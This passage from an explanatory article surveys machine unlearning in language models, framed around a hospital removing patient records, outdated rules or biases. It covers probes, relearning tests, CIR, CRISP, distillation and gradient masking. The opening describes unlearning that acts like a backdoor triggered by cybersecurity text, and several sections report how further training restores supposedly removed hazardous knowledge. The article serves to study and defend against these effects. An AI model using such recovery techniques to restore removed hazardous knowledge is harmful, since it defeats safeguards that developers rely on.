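When the model detects text about cybersecurity, a disturbance spoils the rest of its computation. Shone and Dunlap compare the mechanism to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. According to 凤凰网, the methods that looked most successful in ordinary tests worked this way. With two of them, the correct answer came first on only 32% to 47% of questions. When the researchers counteracted the disturbance, the figure rose to between 72% and 84%. They had not taught the model anything new, so the knowledge must have been there already.

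**Some methods block the answer near the output.** The model works out the answer in its middle layers, and the last layers then suppress it. The press report lists gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method designed to withstand further training) in this group. Suppression in the last layers fits the late change in activations that *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* found.

The first mechanism would be a particular problem for a withdrawn patient record. A model whose answers break down whenever Mrs A's name appears must still recognise the name. Like a refusal, the breakdown would suggest that her record had once been in the training data.

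The companion study suggests what real removal might look like. 凤凰网 reports that when researchers disabled the neurons that help a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead of García Márquez. A retrained model would make the same kind of plausible guess. For 15 of the 18 facts in that study, the researchers had to disable 44 to 273 neurons to change the answer.

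It is unclear how well such findings carry over to larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so a larger model's behavior may be harder to explain in terms of a few neurons.

### Deprecated programming knowledge

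A deprecated function in programming is like the outdated treatment rule. The developers of a software library have replaced the function and advise programmers to stop using it, but a language model that learned from older code will keep suggesting it.

*Suppression is not Deletion* (2026) examined four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent with a retain term and a version of weight subtraction, on code models with about seven billion weights. The researchers saved each model at several points during unlearning and trained probes to tell deprecated from current usage. At every point, the probes worked about as well as they did on the original model. A small amount of further training also made the models suggest the deprecated functions again, in two model families and with two libraries.

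Together, the two results are good evidence of suppression. The probes alone would be weaker evidence, because it can be useful for a model to distinguish old usage from new. A programmer who avoids a deprecated function still recognises it. A medical model that gives the current treatment rule should ideally recognise the old one too, so that it can warn a doctor whose notes follow it. When a hospital asks for an outdated rule to be unlearned, it should care less about whether a probe can find the rule than about whether the model recommends it, including after the next update.

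### Whether the model still knows a name

A hospital may want to know whether its model still has any information about a person, without choosing a particular fact to look for. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a test for this. They put a question to the model twice, once with the name and once with a description that does not identify anyone, and subtract the activations:

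Δ = a(question with the name) − a(question without it)

The researchers do this for many questions about the same subject. The differences should point in similar directions if the model contains knowledge of the subject and scatter if it doesn't. The researchers average the differences within each of ten batches, then score the scatter as 1 minus the average squared cosine between the batches' directions. Identical directions score 0 and perpendicular ones score 1.

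In each of ten models, 96 questions about Harry Potter scored lower than 100 questions about TOFU's invented authors, by 0.69 on average. But the Harry Potter questions all concern one series of novels, whereas the 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five authors, since each author has only 20 questions. The differences could scatter more for TOFU just because its names vary more. A better check would use the same names in two copies of a model, only one of which had learned about them.

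After unlearning, the researchers tended to recover less information by putting examples in the prompt when scatter was higher (a correlation of about −0.5). With other recovery methods, higher scatter sometimes went with more recovery, so measuring scatter can't replace trying to recover the information.

Peleg and colleagues note that there is "no true oracle" for what a model knows, because nobody can afford to train a new model from scratch with each subject left out. For notes learned in fine-tuning, a hospital can use a model retrained without those notes as the reference.

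### Examining a model that has unlearned a patient

None of these studies used a medical model, and most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions about knowledge learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger's results on birthdays suggest that some methods remove fine-tuned facts, such as those in patient notes, more thoroughly than pretrained knowledge. Multiple-choice scores can also exaggerate how much knowledge remains. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* found that only 40% to 47% of the answers that unlearned models appeared to recover were genuine. The others came with contradictory reasoning or broken text.

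A hospital could run a probe test on 1,000 invented trial patients like those in the relearning example, randomly assigned to four treatment arms. It would teach a test copy of its model about all 1,000, then make the copy unlearn 100. For each version of the model, it would train a probe on 700 of the retained patients to predict a patient's treatment arm, then test the probe on the other 200 retained patients and the 100 forgotten ones. Suppose the results were as follows.

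| Model | Retained patients, probe correct | Forgotten patients, probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% |
| Unlearned with method 1 | 88% | 75% |
| Unlearned with method 2 | 88% | 26% |
| Never taught the 100 patients | 90% | 25% |

Method 1 left most of the information in place, regardless of what the model writes when asked. Method 2 looks much better, and its result is more credible because the first column shows that the probe works on this model. The information could still survive in a form that the probe can't read, so the hospital would also need to question the model and run a relearning test. It should also compare the probabilities of full answers and check whether the model responds unusually to the forgotten names.

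### Examining a model that has unlearned a bias

A probe that can read a patient's sex from the activations does not show that a bias remains. The model needs that information to answer questions about pregnancy or drug doses, and the patient's note often contains it. Leaving out the word "woman" may not remove the patient's sex from the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe another's activations in words and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. The descriptions mentioned traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so a hospital should treat the descriptions as leads to check.

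The useful question is whether sex still affects the decision, such as the cardiology referral in the earlier example. Software can turn the activations at each layer into provisional answer probabilities, although these are less reliable in the early layers. The hospital could then calculate the gap at each layer l:

average of r_l(c, man) − r_l(c, woman)

If the gap were 20 percentage points in the middle layers and zero at the output, the unlearning would probably have blocked the bias only in the later layers, and a later update to the model might bring it back. A small gap in every layer would be more reassuring.

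The hospital could also change the activations that represent the patient's sex, leave the rest of the case alone, and see whether the recommendation changes. This tests the influence of sex directly, but only if the researchers have found all the model's representations of it. Ahsan and Wallace's attempt to switch off race features shows how difficult that is in realistic notes. Changing the activations for sex should still alter answers that ought to depend on sex.

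## Methods designed to prevent recovery

Further training has restored much of what older approximate methods were meant to remove. To prevent this, some methods rebuild part of the model, while others change its weights more selectively or prepare for removal before training begins.

### Repeating the fine-tuning

A hospital can prevent recovery through exact unlearning, which means repeating the fine-tuning or training a new adapter without the patient's notes. The new model then contains nothing calculated from those notes that further training could restore.

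The hospital also has to repeat every update it made after training on the patient's notes. If it fine-tuned the model on those notes in January and updated it monthly until June, the June weights still depend on them. Saving a copy of the weights before each update limits the work, because the hospital can restart from the last copy made before it trained on the notes.

Splitting the data can reduce the work further. Suppose the hospital divides its 40,000 notes into ten parts, keeps all of each patient's notes in the same part, and trains a separate adapter on each part. To answer a question, it runs the model once with each adapter and averages the predictions. When one patient withdraws, the hospital retrains only the adapter that was trained on that patient's notes, which takes a tenth of the original computation.

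The saving shrinks when requests arrive in batches. With k parts and m requests from randomly distributed patients, the expected number of adapters to retrain is

k[1 − (1 − 1/k)^m]

With ten parts, an average of 4.1 adapters need retraining after five requests and 8.8 after twenty. Splitting the notes also has a clinical drawback, because each adapter learns from only 4,000 of them, which may include hardly any cases of a rare disease.

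Adding the adapters together would avoid running the model ten times, but *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found that performance generally fell when more than one adapter was active. Their adapters covered different subjects, such as virology and nuclear physics, so adapters trained on similar hospital notes might combine better.

The same experiments give some evidence that discarding an adapter removes the specialist knowledge it added. The researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on general text, froze it, and trained one adapter per specialist subject. Without a subject's adapter, the model resisted a short period of retraining on that subject about as well as a model never trained on it. This is expected, because the specialist texts had never changed the frozen weights.

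The result depended on good labels. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, unlabelled specialist texts went into the base model. With the adapters off, the base model then predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. A hospital would make the same mistake on a small scale if it overlooked a referral letter that repeats a patient's history, because the new fine-tuning run would put the history back into the model.

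Repeating the fine-tuning can't remove what the base model had already learned. Suppose the base model recommends a cardiology referral 12 percentage points more often for men than for women, and fine-tuning on biased notes widens the gap to 20. Starting again without those notes might undo the extra eight points, but the new run would still begin with a gap of 12. Fine-tuning on fair notes could narrow that gap, but only by adding new training to a model that already has the bias.

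Comparing copies of a model from before and after a deletion can also expose what was deleted, so the hospital should destroy the old copies once it has tested the new model.

### Leaving general features alone

Approximate methods are the only option when the base model already contained the information. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) argue that such methods fail because they mostly damage general knowledge. In a small Llama model, unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much, by their measure. Further training on related text can repair the shared knowledge, which also restores the fact about Paris.

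CIR tries to change only what is specific to the unwanted fact. The usual update to a layer's weights is the product of the activations entering the layer and the gradients at its output. CIR filters both before multiplying them:

1. Software records the activations and gradients for the forget set.
2. It finds their average and the directions in which they vary most across the texts. These directions mostly carry general information, such as grammar or the subject.
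3. It removes those directions: a − Σ (a·vᵢ)vᵢ, where a is a list of activations and each vᵢ is one of the common directions, with length 1. It does the same to the gradients.
4. It calculates the update from what is left.

Suppose the activations for two patients' prescriptions are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), where the first number roughly represents "this is a prescription" and the other two distinguish the patients. The activations have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so an update aimed at one patient would affect the other almost as much. After CIR removes the first number, the activations are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their cosine similarity is 0.

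Sondej and Yang stop unlearning as soon as the model's error on ordinary text rises by 0.1%. In 50 test runs, further training could usually reverse the unlearning that happened after this point, but not what happened before it. This may partly explain the high recovery rates in Deeb and Roger's 2024 test, which allowed much more damage to the model.

In its main reported result, CIR reduced accuracy after retraining by over 30 times as much as the best older method. The ratio is this large mainly because the older method had little lasting effect, which must have been a reduction of no more than two or three percentage points. Xiao and colleagues give a clearer picture in their own tests of CIR. The table shows accuracy on cybersecurity questions, which was 57.6% before unlearning. "Feed-forward loss" is the loss Sondej and Yang designed for CIR. It trains the feed-forward layers to stop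 producing their original outputs.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| Feed-forward loss alone | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| Feed-forward loss with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| Feed-forward loss with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

CIR made a large difference with the feed-forward loss but only a small one with RMU. Even in the better case, accuracy returned to 12 points above guessing, so CIR had not removed everything.

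MCU (Minor Component Unlearning) is Xiao and colleagues' own addition, which keeps the loss itself from acting on the common directions. They estimate that retraining for T steps reverses a share of the change along each direction equal to

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is how much the activations vary in that direction and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to recover. The theory suggests that MCU should work well alone, but it barely helped without CIR. With RMU, for example, it lowered accuracy after retraining only from 54.6% to 53.9%.

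CIR takes very little compute. Sondej and Yang unlearned 112 biology facts in 251 seconds on one graphics processor, or about two seconds per fact. But they used short sentences that stated little except the unwanted fact, and found that unnecessary text caused much more damage. A hospital would probably have to rewrite a patient's notes in this form before using CIR to unlearn them.

Unlearning a single patient's information poses another difficulty, because CIR worked best when the common directions came from the forget set itself. If every text in that set is about Mrs A, her identity is something the texts have in common, and CIR might preserve it. The hospital could try to avoid this by calculating the directions from many patients' notes, but it would need to test whether that works.

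Sondej and Yang warn that their approach needs more work before it can remove tendencies, such as deceptiveness. It assumes that common features are irrelevant, but the features behind a tendency may appear in a large share of texts. The same problem applies to removing a bias in how a model treats men and women.

### Suppressing chosen features permanently

Ahsan and Wallace used sparse autoencoders to switch off race features while a model was running. CRISP uses the same kind of network to choose features but then trains the model's weights to stop producing them. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, describe two stages:

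1. Software compares texts on the unwanted subject with harmless texts from the same field. In each chosen layer, it takes up to 50 features that are active more often in the unwanted texts, and keeps those whose total activity there is at least three times as high.
2. An adapter learns to reduce these features on the unwanted texts while keeping the activations on harmless texts close to the original.

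With Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP reduced accuracy on hazardous biology from 68.3% to 30.9%, while accuracy on school and college biology fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. RMU reduced the two scores to 34.5% and 67.8%. The model also wrote better about related subjects after CRISP than after RMU, although CRISP still lowered its fluency score from 1.24 to 0.77 out of 2. This precision would be useful to a hospital that wanted to remove knowledge of one disease from a model that must still discuss similar ones.

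Ashuach and colleagues do not report a relearning test, and they acknowledge that some information may remain in the weights. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) reports such a test on 18 subjects, including Harry Potter and the Second World War. After CRISP, Llama answered 36.9% of multiple-choice questions about the unlearned subjects correctly. When the researchers then trained the unlearned models on a few paragraphs about each subject, accuracy returned to between 70% and 76% for CRISP and the other earlier methods they compared.

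The paragraphs may have supplied some of the answers, but they probably explain little of the recovery, because the same training raised accuracy to only 35% with the researchers' own strongest method.

That method also edits the token embeddings, which CRISP leaves unchanged. It breaks the embeddings into shared components, identifies those related to the unwanted subject, and subtracts them from the relevant tokens. Adding this step to RMU or CRISP reduced Llama's accuracy after retraining by 31% to 33%. Editing the embeddings alone left accuracy at 45.8% even before retraining. This result is another reason to doubt that STEU, which edits embeddings but leaves the encoder frozen, removes knowledge of a disease.

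CRISP is a poor fit for removing a single patient's record, because a sparse autoencoder trained on general text is unlikely to have a feature for that patient. Editing embeddings has a similar problem, since changing the embedding of "Smith" would affect every patient with that surname.

### Training a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing model (the teacher). Developers use it to make smaller and cheaper models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that it can also keep unwanted knowledge from passing to the student.

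The researchers first tested an ideal case. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their outputs were almost identical. By the usual standard, which compares only behaviour, this was nearly perfect unlearning. Yet when both models were trained on Korean again, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English one. A randomly initialised model trained to imitate the same English model relearned Korean about as slowly as the English model did. The usual standard would miss this difference.

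In practice, the ideal teacher does not exist, so Lee and colleagues used models unlearned with approximate methods. Again, students that started with random weights relearned much more slowly than their teachers. The benefit was smaller when the teacher was worse. After RMU, for example, the teacher in an arithmetic test correctly answered only 62% of the problems it was supposed to retain and still answered 6.8% of those it was supposed to forget.

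Starting from random weights is almost as expensive as training the original model, so the researchers also tried a partial reset, called UNDO:

θ_new = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

UNDO shrinks a model's weights and adds random noise, N, then trains the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one. α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 2.0 becomes 0.8 plus a small random number. A larger α slows relearning but requires more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the unwanted data, using 60% to 80% of the computation.

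The results were weaker on a more realistic task. UNDO made Gemma 2 2B relearn hazardous knowledge more slowly but lowered its general knowledge score by about 4.9%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little distillation, because they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of the model's original training data.

The findings have also prompted a pessimistic argument that no unlearning method can both require little compute and be robust. Because the same weights support many abilities, removing one means rebuilding much of what it shares with the others. On this view, the dependable options are to never train the model on the material, or to damage the model so badly that it has to relearn almost everything, and even severe damage may not be enough.

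The argument is most convincing for broad abilities such as using a language. A fact about one patient probably depends on much less of the network, and the results for CIR suggest that methods that need little compute can at least make single facts much harder to recover.

Few hospitals could afford to distil an entire base model, but a hospital could distil its unlearned model into a fresh copy of the base model, which was never trained on the patient's notes. This might help if the hospital no longer had the other notes it needed to repeat the fine-tuning. However, the fresh copy would learn anything the unlearned model still revealed about the patient, and hidden traits may pass more easily between models that share the same starting weights. If the hospital still has the other notes, repeating the fine-tuning on those alone (exact unlearning) is simpler and safer.

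### Reserving part of the model before training

A developer who knows in advance which subjects it may want to remove can confine them to particular weights. Selective gradient masking does this by reserving a small part of every layer. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested it on a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, from which they wanted to remove biology:

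1. When the model trains on an article labelled as biology, only the reserved weights change.
2. For some of the other articles, software sets the reserved weights to zero, so the model learns to work without them.
3. The remaining articles, which may include unlabelled biology, can change all the weights.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

After selective gradient masking, the model needed 350 steps of further training on biology to reach the level of an ordinary model, compared with 50 steps after RMU. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also took 350 steps, so masking was about as effective as leaving those articles out.

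It also worked well when some labels were missing. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million Spanish tokens. Unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights, because those weights already specialised in Spanish.

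Selective gradient masking made training 5% or 6% less efficient, according to the paper's two estimates. Shilov and colleagues stress that their models were tiny by current standards and that their tests measured only how well the models predicted text. They also expect that a model could still use removed knowledge if someone supplied it in the prompt.

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which Roland and colleagues introduced in July 2026, extends the idea to several subjects. It adds a small module for each subject to every layer. The output of the expanded part of the layer is

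h_out = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + …

where h is the input, E₁ is the general part, and each other E is a subject's module. Setting m to 1 or 0 switches a module on or off. A text on virology always trains the virology module. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the research, describes the general weights as frozen during this step. In the main experiment, however, they also learned from about half of the specialist batches.

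With four modules, one training run produces 16 possible models. In the 800-million-weight experiment, switching off a module worked about as well as training a separate model without that subject, and the removed knowledge was about as hard to restore with further training. When half of the labels were missing, GRAM also removed more than discarding adapters did. Its model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for adapters. The pattern of removal was the same in models with up to five billion weights.

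The retraining test was fairly mild. It used about half a million tokens per subject, whereas Shilov and colleagues used 92 million. Roland and colleagues expect that much more training would partly restore the knowledge, just as it would partly teach it to a model that had never learned it. They also don't know whether later fine-tuning would strengthen or weaken the separation, which matters for a hospital that fine-tunes the model on its own notes. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models, and says some knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

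### Which method suits which request

Nobody appears to have tested these methods on a language model trained on patient notes, so the table is a judgement based on how the methods work and on evidence from other fields.

| Method | Patient's record | Disease category | Outdated rule | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated fine-tuning | Best choice | Best choice for the code | Only what fine-tuning added | Only what fine-tuning added |
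| CIR | Possible, with care | Possible for specific facts | Most promising | Unsuitable in its current form |
| CRISP | Unlikely to work | Possible, but the knowledge may return | Probably too imprecise | Untested |
| Distillation | Possible if the notes are no longer available | Mainly for base-model developers | Mainly for base-model developers | Only if the teacher is already fair |
| Gradient masking or GRAM | Impractical for one person | Only if the developer planned for it | Hard to plan for | No clear set of texts to separate |

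The hospital can repeat the fine-tuning with the same notes but without the unreliable kidney failure label. The model would then learn as much as before about heart failure and diabetes. It would also retain information about what kidney failure is, which the hospital did not ask to remove.

An outdated treatment rule is closer to the single facts in the CIR experiments. After removing the old rule, the hospital would have to teach the model the current one and check that this training did not bring the old one back. Planning ahead would not have helped, because the rule was still good advice when the developer trained the base model.

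Distillation into a student with random weights has the clearest rationale for removing a bias in the base model, because the student learns only from the teacher's answers. The teacher would first have to treat men and women fairly across a very wide range of cases, since the student would learn any bias left in those answers.

A hospital can still plan ahead on a smaller scale. If it licenses notes from three outside registries, it can train a separate adapter on each registry's notes and discard that adapter when the licence expires. It would need to check how well the adapters work together and keep each registry's notes out of all other training data.
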